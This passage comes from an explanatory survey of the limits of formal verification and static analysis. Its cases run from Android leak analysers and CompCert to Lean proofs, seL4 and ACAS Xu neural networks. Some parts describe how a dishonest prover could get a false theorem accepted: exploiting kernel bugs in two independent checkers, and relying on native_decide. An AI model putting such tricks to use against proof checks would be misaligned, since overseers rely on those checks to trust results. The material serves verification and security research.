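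Christakis and colleagues started from a list of Clousot's assumptions, which its designers helped them write, but such a list can leave out assumptions the designers made by accident. Bonett, Kafle and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Flaws in Security-Focused Static Analysis Tools for Android using Systematic Mutation*, looked for these unlisted assumptions. Their system, µSE, puts data leaks into apps to see whether an analyser catches them. It adapts mutation testing, in which engineers put small faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them.

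In a simple planted leak, one line reads the phone's time zone, which stands in for private data, and another writes it to the device's log. The researchers put some leaks at the start of every method in an app. For others, they put the reading in one method and the writing in another that Android calls later, or they passed the time zone through extra steps before writing it. They planted no leaks that depended on reflection or other limitations the tools' designers had already admitted.

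Many planted leaks can't happen because the app never runs the code that contains them. µSE therefore operates the altered app automatically and keeps only the leaks that occur. The researchers then run an analyser on the app. When it misses a leak, a researcher works out which calls led to the leak, rebuilds them in a tiny app and runs the analyser on that. If it misses the leak again, the researcher has confirmed a flaw and has a small example that others can check.

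In the 2018 study, Bonett and colleagues planted 7,584 leaks in seven apps and saw 2,026 of them occur. FlowDroid, which had also missed many methods in the Android call-graph studies, missed 48.7% of these leaks. Argus missed 73.1% and DroidSafe 4.1%. These rates depend on where the researchers put the leaks, and a single flaw can cause many misses, so they aren't estimates of how many real leaks the tools miss. The causes of the misses are more informative than the rates. Bonett and colleagues traced FlowDroid's misses to 13 flaws that neither its paper nor its documentation mentioned, and isolated each one within an hour.

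Ami, Kafle and colleagues (2020) extended the work in *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques*. They brought the totals to 15 apps and 8,250 leaks that occurred, and found nine more undocumented flaws in Argus and three in HornDroid. The 25 flaws fall into five classes:

| What the analyser got wrong | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
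| It overlooked a method that Android calls | 11 | Argus missed leaks in the methods that fill a scrolling list |
| It overlooked a call that another method makes indirectly | 2 | FlowDroid lost track of a task handed over to run in the background |
| It mishandled unnamed classes that programmers define where they use them | 2 | FlowDroid missed a message receiver set up inside another message receiver |
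| It lost data that passed between methods running at different times | 7 | FlowDroid missed a leak split between two methods that respond to location updates |
| It mishandled the basic methods that start a screen or part of one | 3 | HornDroid missed leaks in `onCreate` |

HornDroid was the first Android analyser with a formal proof of soundness, but it missed a leak entirely inside `onCreate`, the method that Android calls first when it opens one of an app's screens. A sound analyser would have caught it, so presumably either the proof's model of Android or the tool's code was wrong. HornDroid also analysed only four of 31 altered apps without crashing or running past a 36-hour limit, and caught 14 of the 46 leaks in them. Ami and colleagues suggest that Argus may be sounder than HornDroid in practice.

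### How flaws passed between tools

Researchers often build new analysers on old ones. IccTA and DidFail use FlowDroid as a component, and both had all 13 of the flaws that Bonett and colleagues found in it. Argus has its own code but takes some ideas from FlowDroid's design, and it had six of the 13. BlueSeal and DroidSafe each had only one of the flaws, although they crashed on some of the small test apps. Like FlowDroid, they use the Java analyser Soot to map a program's possible paths, but their designers extended the map in new ways.

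Tools can also share flaws without sharing code. FlowDroid and HornDroid had all nine of the flaws that Ami and colleagues found in Argus, although the three were independent projects. Each of the 25 flaws appeared in at least two of the seven analysers tested. So if a user runs two of these analysers and neither gives a warning, the second result may add little to the first.

The most widespread flaw was that FlowDroid 1.5 did not support fragments, which are reusable parts of an app's screen. More than 90% of the most popular apps on Google Play used fragments. At least 13 research tools had used or extended FlowDroid 1.5, and none of their designers had acknowledged the problem.

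Bonett and colleagues wrote a fix, which FlowDroid's maintainers accepted in December 2017, but later releases still missed leaks in fragments. Version 2.7.1 also missed two kinds of leak that versions 2.5.1 and 2.6.1 had caught, so a list of an analyser's flaws may be out of date by the next release.

### What a list of assumptions is worth

Clousot's assumptions were listed and did no harm that anyone could find, whereas the Android analysers' flaws were unlisted and each caused a leak to be missed. Much of this contrast comes from how the researchers looked, so it doesn't show that writing an assumption down makes it safe. Christakis and colleagues searched tested code for errors that were already there, while Bonett and colleagues planted leaks wherever they could, so there was always a leak for an analyser to miss. The array example shows that Clousot could miss planted errors too. Neither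 Android study counted how many real apps leak data through the flaws it found.

Planted leaks are still the fairer test for a security tool, because malware writers look for gaps. A public list of an analyser's unchecked assumptions might help them, but users can benefit too, for example by testing the code that the analyser didn't check. Without such a list, users of FlowDroid 1.5 had no reason to pay special attention to fragments.

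### Testing what the analyser only assumed

In *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2012) first proposed "assumed" statements to record what a checker assumes without checking. Other checkers, or tests, could then check what the first had left out. The paper's experiments suggested that this finds more errors than checking alone, testing alone, or combining the two without recording the assumptions.

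*Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions* (2016) applies the idea to Clousot and Pex, a tool that generates tests. Pex runs a method on one input, records the conditions that determined the execution path, and then solves for an input that leads to a different path. This can find errors that other techniques miss, but Pex may run out of time while exploring paths that Clousot has already proved correct.

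Suppose a method for bank deposits sends an amount for review if it is zero, negative or above 50,000, and otherwise adds it to the balance. The method ends with an assertion that the balance has not gone down. Clousot verifies the assertion assuming that the addition doesn't overflow. If the balance is close to 2,147,483,647, a deposit can turn it into a large negative number, and the assertion fails.

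The researchers mark the assertion as "verified a", where `a` is a variable that starts as true and becomes false if the addition overflows. As long as `a` is true, Clousot's proof applies and a test can't break the assertion. The researchers' tool therefore adds statements that stop such tests as early as possible. A test whose deposit goes to review never reaches the addition, so Pex abandons the test before exploring the review code, which might have many paths. Just before the addition, another statement stops every test in which the sum won't overflow. Of the tests Pex would have generated for this method, only the one that exposes the error runs to the end.

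Earlier combinations of analysers and test generators skipped any assertion that the analyser had not warned about. With an analyser that ignores overflow, they would skip the failing deposit too. Without a record of the analyser's assumptions, a tester who relies on it can test less of the code that needs testing.

Christakis and colleagues tried their technique on 101 methods. Compared with running Pex on the same annotated code without steering, it reduced the number of tests from 637 to 535 but increased the number that exercised something unverified from 336 to 360. Testing time fell by 52% on the 72 methods for which every version of the technique generated the same number of those tests.

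The steering also raised the number of failing tests from 145 to 150. The increase doesn't contradict the finding that Clousot's assumptions hid no errors. Pex tests each method in isolation, so some failures may come from inputs that the rest of the program would never supply. The steering also directs Pex towards assertions that Clousot tried and failed to verify, and a failure there isn't caused by a false assumption.

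### Choosing where to be unsound

If some omissions are harmless and others hide bugs, a designer can try to keep only the harmless ones. *Machine-Learning-Guided Selectively Unsound Static Analysis* (Heo, Oh and Yi, 2017) does this for loops and library calls, which cause many false alarms in C analysers. Designers often have their tools follow every loop only once and ignore what unknown library calls do.

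Suppose a program contains two loops. The first moves along the fixed text "hello world" and stops at the end. The second counts up to a number the user supplies, and the program then uses the result as a position in the same text. If the user's number is too large, the program reads past the end of the text, which is a buffer overflow. An analyser that follows both loops fully finds this bug, but it also gives a false alarm about the first loop because it can't work out that the loop stops in time. An analyser that follows each loop only once avoids the false alarm but misses the bug. The best choice is to cut the first loop short and follow the second fully.

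To learn which loops to cut short, Heo and colleagues used programs whose bugs were known. They ran the analyser with one loop cut short at a time. If it still found as many real bugs and gave fewer false alarms, they labelled that loop harmless. They did the same for library calls, then trained a classifier to recognise harmless cases from features such as whether the loop's condition involves a constant. The analyser treats everything else soundly. They reasoned that harmless loops resemble each other, while bugs arise in too many ways for a classifier to learn them all.

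They tested each program with a classifier trained on the others:

| Bugs to find | What the analyser skipped | Bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 buffer overflows | Nothing | 118 | 677 |
| | All repeated loop passes and library calls | 33 | 104 |
| | Those the classifier judged harmless | 100 | 264 |
| 106 format-string bugs | Nothing | 106 | 273 |
| | All library calls | 16 | 5 |
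| | Those the classifier judged harmless | 92 | 28 |

(A format-string bug lets a user's unchecked input control how a program formats its output, which attackers can exploit. Even the version that skipped nothing missed 20 buffer overflows, because the underlying analyser has other shortcuts.)

When the analyser skipped every repeated loop pass and library call, it missed 85 of the 118 buffer overflows it could otherwise find. These are deliberate omissions of a well-known kind, so Clousot's good result doesn't hold for such omissions in general. The programs in the two studies also differ in an important way, because Heo and colleagues chose ones with known bugs.

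The classifier recovered most of the lost bugs with a moderate increase in false alarms, although the format-string result depends heavily on one program. Of the 106 bugs, 65 were in that program, sdop, and the selective analyser found them all. In the other 12 programs it found 27 of 41 bugs, or 66%, while the version that ignored every library call found 16.

The training method also has a weakness, because Heo and colleagues tested whether each loop or call was harmless to skip by skipping only that one. The analyser may still find a bug when it skips either of two loops but miss it when it skips both.

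Some bugs also occur in loops that look harmless. In the manual-page program man, one line can write past the end of a short text, and a later loop scans that text for its end. The classifier had learned that loops over fixed text are usually safe, so the analyser cut this loop short and missed an overflow there. It did report the earlier bad write, and fixing that would remove both bugs. Heo and colleagues found that most of the bugs their analyser missed shared a cause with one it had caught.

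## Bugs found in software that had been proved correct

Engineers can avoid an analyser's gaps by proving a program correct, since a proof covers every case in its scope. Programs proved correct have still crashed, lost data and given wrong answers. Researchers usually traced these failures to unproved code around the program, a fault in the tools that checked the proof, or an error in the specification.

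### Three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each came with a machine-checked proof that its servers follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers read the code, ran the systems on simulated faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

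| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The shim layer is the thin layer of code that connects the proved code to the operating system and the network. None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol, although the researchers spent more than eight months on the work and looked specifically for protocol bugs.

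One of Chapar's bugs broke the property that its developers had proved. The property is causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees an update can also see the earlier updates that may have led to it. If Bob answers Alice's question, for example, nobody should see the answer without the question. The proof assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's servers exchanged updates through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. Fonseca and colleagues broke the property with three clients on different servers:

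1. Client A stores "NA" under the name `key`, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name `key-effect`.
3. The network delivers A's first packet, the one containing "NA", to client C's server a second time.
4. The server checks that it has already applied every update that this one depends on. It has, so it applies the old update again and overwrites "Request" with "NA".
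5. Client C reads "Reply" under `key-effect` but "NA" under `key`.

Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network matches their model. They were right, but any network that duplicated a packet violated that assumption. A lost packet could also keep the server's clients from ever seeing the update it carried or any later update that depended on it.

Verdi's shim layer had similar bugs in how it handled disks. It saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed the data.

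Another Verdi bug is harder to classify. When a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the leading server ran out of stack memory (the space a program uses to track unfinished function calls) and crashed. The function that crashed came from the proved code, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it would need. Fonseca and colleagues counted this as a shim-layer bug because the fault arose in the software that ran the code. So although they found no protocol bugs, a server did crash while running proved code.

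IronFleet had no shim-layer bugs and the fewest unproved components, but one of its tools, NuBuild, could approve any program, including one that asserted "false". NuBuild ran the proof checker on each file and read its output. If the solver used by the checker crashed, the checker printed an error count that left out the crash, then a separate message reporting it. NuBuild stopped reading after the error count, so it missed the crash. The IronFleet package made this failure likely because it combined a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, which prevented the solver from starting.

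Fonseca and colleagues turned their tests into a toolkit, PK, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It runs Verdi's shim layer without the proved code and simulates duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and spurious system errors. It also gives the verification tools work that should fail and checks whether they report the failure. PK misses the stack overflow, one tool bug and one specification bug. Because the researchers built PK after finding the bugs, this result does not show how many unknown bugs it would catch in another system.

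### A compiler tested with random programs

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program should. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it with Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

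Six of the bugs made CompCert silently generate wrong code, and all six were in its unproved front end, which reads the C source. In one, CompCert treated `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although the part in brackets is always 0 or 1 and the comparison is therefore always true. Partly in response to the reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover some of the tricky conversions that had gone wrong. Two other bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into machine code, rejected the oversized numbers, so the affected programs failed to compile rather than compiling incorrectly.

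Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimises a program, after about six years of processor time. They found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. This is strong evidence for CompCert's proof, which covers the middle end, because they had designed Csmith mainly to find bugs there and had tuned the 80 probabilities behind its random choices by hand.

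Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed the bugs in CompCert and two variants. None was in the proved parts. Two were in the front end, and most were in the last stage, which expands the proved compiler's output and prints it as text for the assembler. In one variant, this stage printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. On four processor families, a faulty test for whether two registers were the same made CompCert compile some memory copies wrongly without a warning. Monniaux and Boulmé thought systematic testing of each case would deal with such bugs.

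They also found that the specifications of some instructions did not list every register the instruction overwrites. These errors apparently never led to wrong code, because CompCert kept no lasting values in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used them and proved it correct, and the new compiler would still have generated wrong code.

Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no CompCert bug caused by its axioms or by the program that translates its proved code from the proof assistant Coq into OCaml. They suggested that academics give these possible sources of error too much attention. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but they considered it very unlikely that a developer would trigger one by accident, fail to notice, and end up with a false theorem about the compiler. This argument is much weaker when the author of a proof may be trying to cheat.

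### Fuzzing a proved compression library

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so programmers can use it to write a program and prove theorems about it. Early in 2026, AI agents used Lean to write lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and prove it correct. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, described the result in the talk *Lean* as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

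One of lean-zip's main theorems concerns a round trip. For all data smaller than one gigabyte, and at every compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The theorem doesn't cover larger inputs or files that lean-zip's own compressor didn't produce, such as one made by an attacker. It would also be true of a "compressor" that left the data unchanged. The project has other theorems about the compression format and its checksums, but a user who relied on this one alone would know little about how lean-zip handles a malicious file.

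A blog post from April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attempt to break lean-zip with the AI model Claude. Its author first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation, in case evidence of a proof made Claude give up early. The author also removed an optional link to the original C library so that Claude would test only the Lean version.

Claude then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on altered inputs to find crashes. Claude combined the fuzzers with tools that detect memory errors and hand-wrote 48 files imitating known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory fault in the application code written in Lean. They did find two bugs elsewhere in the system or outside its proofs.

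The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which no theorems had been proved. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file, and the code tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure against the archive's real size. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore made the program run out of memory and crash.

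The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses when it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory, with the extra 24 for its own records. A 64-bit computer can hold no number larger than 2⁶⁴ − 1 in this calculation, so if n had that value, the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved a tiny block and let the program read far more data into it than the block could hold. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

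A 156-byte archive could trigger the overflow too, because the archive reader passed the size in the header straight to the runtime. If the reader had checked the size first, this archive would have triggered neither bug. The runtime would still have contained the overflow bug, and other Lean programs could have triggered it.

The post wrongly calls the code that Claude tested "purely the verified code". That code included the archive reader, which, as the post later explains, had no theorems even before the author removed them from the rest of the code. Someone who read only the description of the set-up would think that the crash contradicted a proof.

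The absence of memory faults is also weaker evidence for lean-zip's theorems than it looks. Lean prevents most such faults in any program, and the fuzzers found none in the archive reader's own code either. Most of Claude's tools detected crashes and memory errors, but the theorem is about whether data are unchanged after compression and decompression. A decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing might have passed the tests.

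### Faults in Lean's checker and compiler

Lean checks every proof with a small program called the kernel. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that let the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so someone who exploited either bug could get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, including a false one.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July (Lean, 2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

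Ramana Kumar discovered the second bug, which was more serious because it worked even against comparator. The kernel did not fully check certain nested data types (Lean 2026, notes of 28 July). An independently written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Lean's developers advised people who have to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

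In a June presentation, Lean (2026) had recommended independent kernels because a disagreement between them can reveal a bug that neither would catch alone. This works well for accidental errors, since two separately written kernels are unlikely to fail on the same proof by chance. But two checkers with unrelated bugs both wrongly accepted Kumar's proof, so an attacker who knows a bug in each can keep them from disagreeing.

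Later in the year, the security company Trail of Bits found a false proof that involved no fault in the kernel. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely large starting position, the function's definition in Lean's logic gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits proved the first result by ordinary evaluation and the second by running the compiled code. Together they implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed in a few lines.

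Lean displayed the proof as correct, but a reader could find the trick with the command `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on. For this theorem, it listed three standard Lean axioms and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name. `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code, so anyone who accepts its axiom also has to trust the compiler. LeanParanoia, a tool on the package site Reservoir, automates this check and rejects theorems that depend on such axioms.

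Printing the axioms shows that a proof relies on the compiler, but not whether the compiler is correct. It also doesn't protect against a faulty kernel, which can accept a false theorem without any added axiom.

### When the specification is wrong

IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Servers often receive a request twice, because a client that gets no reply sends it again. If the request is to add 1 to a counter, carrying it out twice gives the wrong total. IronFleet did discard duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that it no longer did, the altered system still passed verification. The developers already knew the specification omitted this requirement and didn't consider it a bug. They added a comment to the code to make the omission clear.

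Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that looks for such omissions by disabling pieces of code at random and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may not require what the disabled code did. To find a change that stopped the system from discarding duplicates, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts for one IronFleet function and 8,015 for another. A developer also has to choose which functions it tests.

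Specification errors can also go unnoticed for years in widely used commercial software. Amazon Web Services (AWS) maintains a library of basic C functions and reruns 169 small proofs about it whenever the code changes. The proofs use CBMC, a tool that checks every behaviour of a function on inputs up to a limited size. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a year spent moving these proofs to other tools. Its main text reports no new bugs in the library but several in the specifications, some at least two years old.

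One specification used a buffer's length where it should have used its capacity. An empty buffer with room for 100 bytes has a length of 0 and a capacity of 100. The specification therefore accepted a buffer whose recorded capacity was 100 bytes even if no memory had been allocated for it. The original proofs had other conditions that ruled out such buffers. Priya and colleagues found the error when they allowed requests for memory to fail, as they can on a real computer. Their report led AWS to review its CBMC proofs, and the review found many other problems.

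Another proof contained an assertion that could never run, because the programmer had written "and" instead of "or" in the condition before it. The assertion passed vacuously, because the case it was meant to test never occurred, and proofs about AI agents can have the same problem. A coverage report had shown that the proof never reached this assertion, but apparently nobody had noticed.

A third proof was supposed to check whether a multiplication produced a number too large to store, but it tested for an overflow in addition instead. To save time, the proof covered only two values of one input, zero and the largest possible number, and the wrong test happened to give the right answer for both. AWS corrected the test by calling a function built into CBMC. But compiling the library for CBMC replaces the library's own multiplication with a call to that same function, so the corrected proof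 doesn't check any code that the library runs in actual use.

An appendix to the paper also describes a fault in a library function that tests whether a block of memory contains only zeroes. The function breaks one of C's rules about data types, so it could give the wrong answer after some compiler optimisations. CBMC missed the fault because here too it was given a substitute for the real code. Priya and colleagues did not know whether the function ever went wrong in practice.

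### Are bugs really concentrated at the boundary?

Bugs in proved software turn up outside the proof partly by definition. If a program violates a proved property, an assumption, the specification or a tool must be wrong, and researchers will record the bug there. But Csmith would have detected wrong code from CompCert's optimiser whatever the cause, and it found none. The scarcity of bugs in that part is a real finding rather than a result of where people looked.

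There is less evidence about distributed systems. Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the answer "Maybe, we just don't know" to the question of whether the proved parts that Fonseca and colleagues examined could have had bugs. Their eight-month study was a serious effort, but it covered only three prototypes with few users.

Fonseca and colleagues also concluded that the bugs in the trusted base lay in a few hundred lines at the edge of the proved code, not in deeper parts such as the operating system. This may well reflect where they looked, because they excluded the operating system, the core of the proof checker and the hardware from their study. The 2026 faults in Lean's runtime, kernel and compiler were all in such deeper parts. AI models helped find at least three of these faults, so people may find more as such searches become cheaper.

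Systems without proofs are also prone to bugs in code that deals with networks and disks. Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from four unproved distributed systems over one year. Communication, crash recovery, logs and snapshots accounted for 46 bugs, the protocols for 12, storage on individual servers for 230, and management tools for 160. The researchers warned against comparing these totals with the 16 bugs in the proved systems, which were much smaller and had far fewer features. The proportions can still help someone decide what to prove. A perfect proof of the protocols would have prevented about 2% of the reported bugs, though a protocol bug may do more damage than most.

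### How seL4 publishes its assumptions

The seL4 microkernel's developers published a list of the assumptions behind their proof. Besides the assembly code, start-up code and hardware, the list covers devices that write to memory without going through the processor. Such a device could overwrite the kernel, so the owner has to do without it or verify the software that controls it. Readers also have to trust that the developers identified all the necessary conditions for one part of the argument, about how the kernel uses its own memory, because the proof checker can't confirm this. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to look at these assumptions first.

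For the kernel's C code, the proof fails if the list is incomplete, so the developers don't have to rely on memory. A post on the seL4 forum, *Which code is verified?*, explains that every piece of C code in the kernel's combined source file either has a proof, has an explicit assumption, or is never called by the kernel.

The developers of a secrecy proof for the seL4 kernel warned that it might miss a leak through parts of the processor that the kernel never reads (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018). For example, someone adapting seL4 to a new processor might forget to clear some extra registers. Within a month of the warning, Anna Lyons found a leak of this kind on a processor for which they had already verified seL4. The kernel failed to clear one piece of the processor's internal state when it switched between programs, so one program could conceivably have used it to signal to another.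 The hardware model had left this state out because the kernel never used it.

Many people don't read such lists. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although seL4's own FAQ explains that the proofs guarantee no such thing. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

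An assumption can also rule out the way someone wants to use the system. The secrecy proof requires the owner to stop devices from interrupting programs, so programs have to check each device repeatedly for new events. An owner who leaves interrupts on can't rely on the theorem, even if they only care about keeping programs out of each other's memory. Murray and van Oorschot thought a version of the theorem for such owners might well be possible, but nobody had proved one.

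## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

A proof about one component doesn't show that the whole system is safe. Research on neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, illustrates this. (A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers set by training on examples.) In 2017, researchers proved that a set of prototype networks would recommend a turn in certain dangerous situations. Five years later, others found encounters in which an aircraft that followed the same networks' advice would nearly hit another.

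### Checking a single decision

ACAS Xu's developers stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. The networks advise the system's own aircraft, the ownship, how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. The system has seven inputs:

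- the distance between the aircraft, ρ
- the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, θ
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, ψ
- the ownship's speed, v_own
- the intruder's speed, v_int
- the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advice

The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time settings and five possible previous pieces of advice. Each network uses the other five inputs to calculate scores for five kinds of advice: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system recommends whichever has the lowest score.

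Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests can cover a continuous range of inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a program of that name that can prove a property for every input in a region. One property concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. In that case, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the property is:

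If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then score(clear of conflict) > min(score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right)).

Reluplex looks for an input in the region that violates the property. Each network contains 300 units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which case applied to each unit, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, far too many to try. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, and it can often rule out a huge number of combinations at once. If it rules them all out, the property holds.

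Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested it on, in about eight hours of computing. It had mixed results on nine other properties. It timed out while checking that one network never recommends a strong turn when vertical separation is large, a property that had to hold for nearly every possible input. It also found an input for which another network's output differed from the original table. Another property failed for 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict.

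Even the property that held for all 42 networks does little to prevent a collision. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they pass in less than a second. A strong turn changes the ownship's heading by 3 degrees per second, which moves it only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 200 feet of each other whatever the network recommends, and a distance below 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. To avoid one, the system would have to recommend a turn much earlier, and this property doesn't cover earlier decisions.

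### What verifiers can do now

Verifiers have improved a lot since Reluplex. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, are now among the smaller networks in an annual competition for these tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list problems involving networks of up to 138 million parameters, although the tools don't necessarily solve all of them. One set of problems covers vision transformers, which share their basic design with large language models, but its two networks have at most three layers and about 76,000 parameters each.

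*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won in both years. It uses graphics processors to calculate limits on a network's outputs. When those limits are too loose, it divides the problem into cases.

### Checking a whole encounter

In flight, a network's advice affects its later inputs. Every second, the system recommends a turn, the ownship follows it, both aircraft move, and the system assesses the new situation, perhaps with a different network. Researchers call a check of one decision "open-loop" and a check of this whole cycle "closed-loop".

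Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed-loop system under favourable assumptions. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows the advice exactly and immediately. If the system is unsafe even under these conditions, the failure can't be attributed to bad sensors or slow pilots.

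Bak and Tran started from collisions and worked backwards:

1. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 small groups with similar positions, speeds and headings.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advice the ownship was following.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier situations and kept the ones in which a network would have given that advice.
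4. They repeated this until no situations remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range.

If the search gets back to that distance, the system can guide the ownship from a normal start into a near-collision. To keep the number of situations finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and angles before passing them to the networks. They replayed each dangerous encounter on the original networks without this rounding, and used finer rounding if the encounter turned out to be safe.

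The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that was also unsafe with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four:

- The system recommended a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship was too slow to get out of the way.
- An intruder approached from behind while the ownship was already moving away from its path. The system turned the ownship back into the path.
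- An ownship flying at 964 feet per second had a near-collision in an encounter that began 75 seconds before the aircraft lost vertical separation.
- In an encounter lasting 159 seconds, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. These angles represent the same direction but are very different numbers to a network, and Bak and Tran suspect that the jump caused the failure.

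The second encounter is the most worrying because the system itself created the danger. These faults are in a research prototype, and the analysis doesn't show whether the original table has them too.

Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters in which the vertical separation was changing, and found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch. If near-collisions occur independently, about 93% of batches that size would contain none. The fastest ownship in any of those near-collisions flew at 343 feet per second, far slower than the 964 feet per second that the backward search found. But the backward search doesn't show how often near-collisions would happen in real flights.

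Bak and Tran did prove the narrower claim that the system with rounded inputs is safe when the ownship flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof makes the same assumptions and covers every intruder speed and direction in the system's operating range. The proof attempt failed for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. To rely on the proof, an engineer would have to build the rounding into the real system.

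Closed-loop tools are still behind the ones that check single decisions. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compare four tools on 12 problems in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, and write that most research still examines networks in isolation. The problems are also narrow. In one, a car with a neural cruise control follows another that suddenly brakes, and the tools must show that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds, given a small range of starting positions and speeds.

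### Certificates for a small neighbourhood

With images, nobody can write down a region that contains every picture of a cat. Researchers usually check a small neighbourhood of one image instead. A local robustness certificate for an image x guarantees that

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then the network puts x′ in the same class as x.

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the images, calculated from the differences between their pixels, and ε is the radius of the neighbourhood.

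The certificate gives no information about images outside the neighbourhood, so the same certificate could be true of two networks that agree on every image inside it and disagree on all others. The neighbourhoods can be very small. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses a radius of 0.3 for handwritten digits. Changing a single pixel from black to white moves an image by a distance of 1, which puts it outside the neighbourhood.

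The certificate also doesn't show that the network's answer is correct. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the answers from Murray's network were certified under exact arithmetic for 46% of test images, but were both certified and correct for only 36%. For the other 10%, the certificate guaranteed that small changes to the image wouldn't alter a wrong answer.

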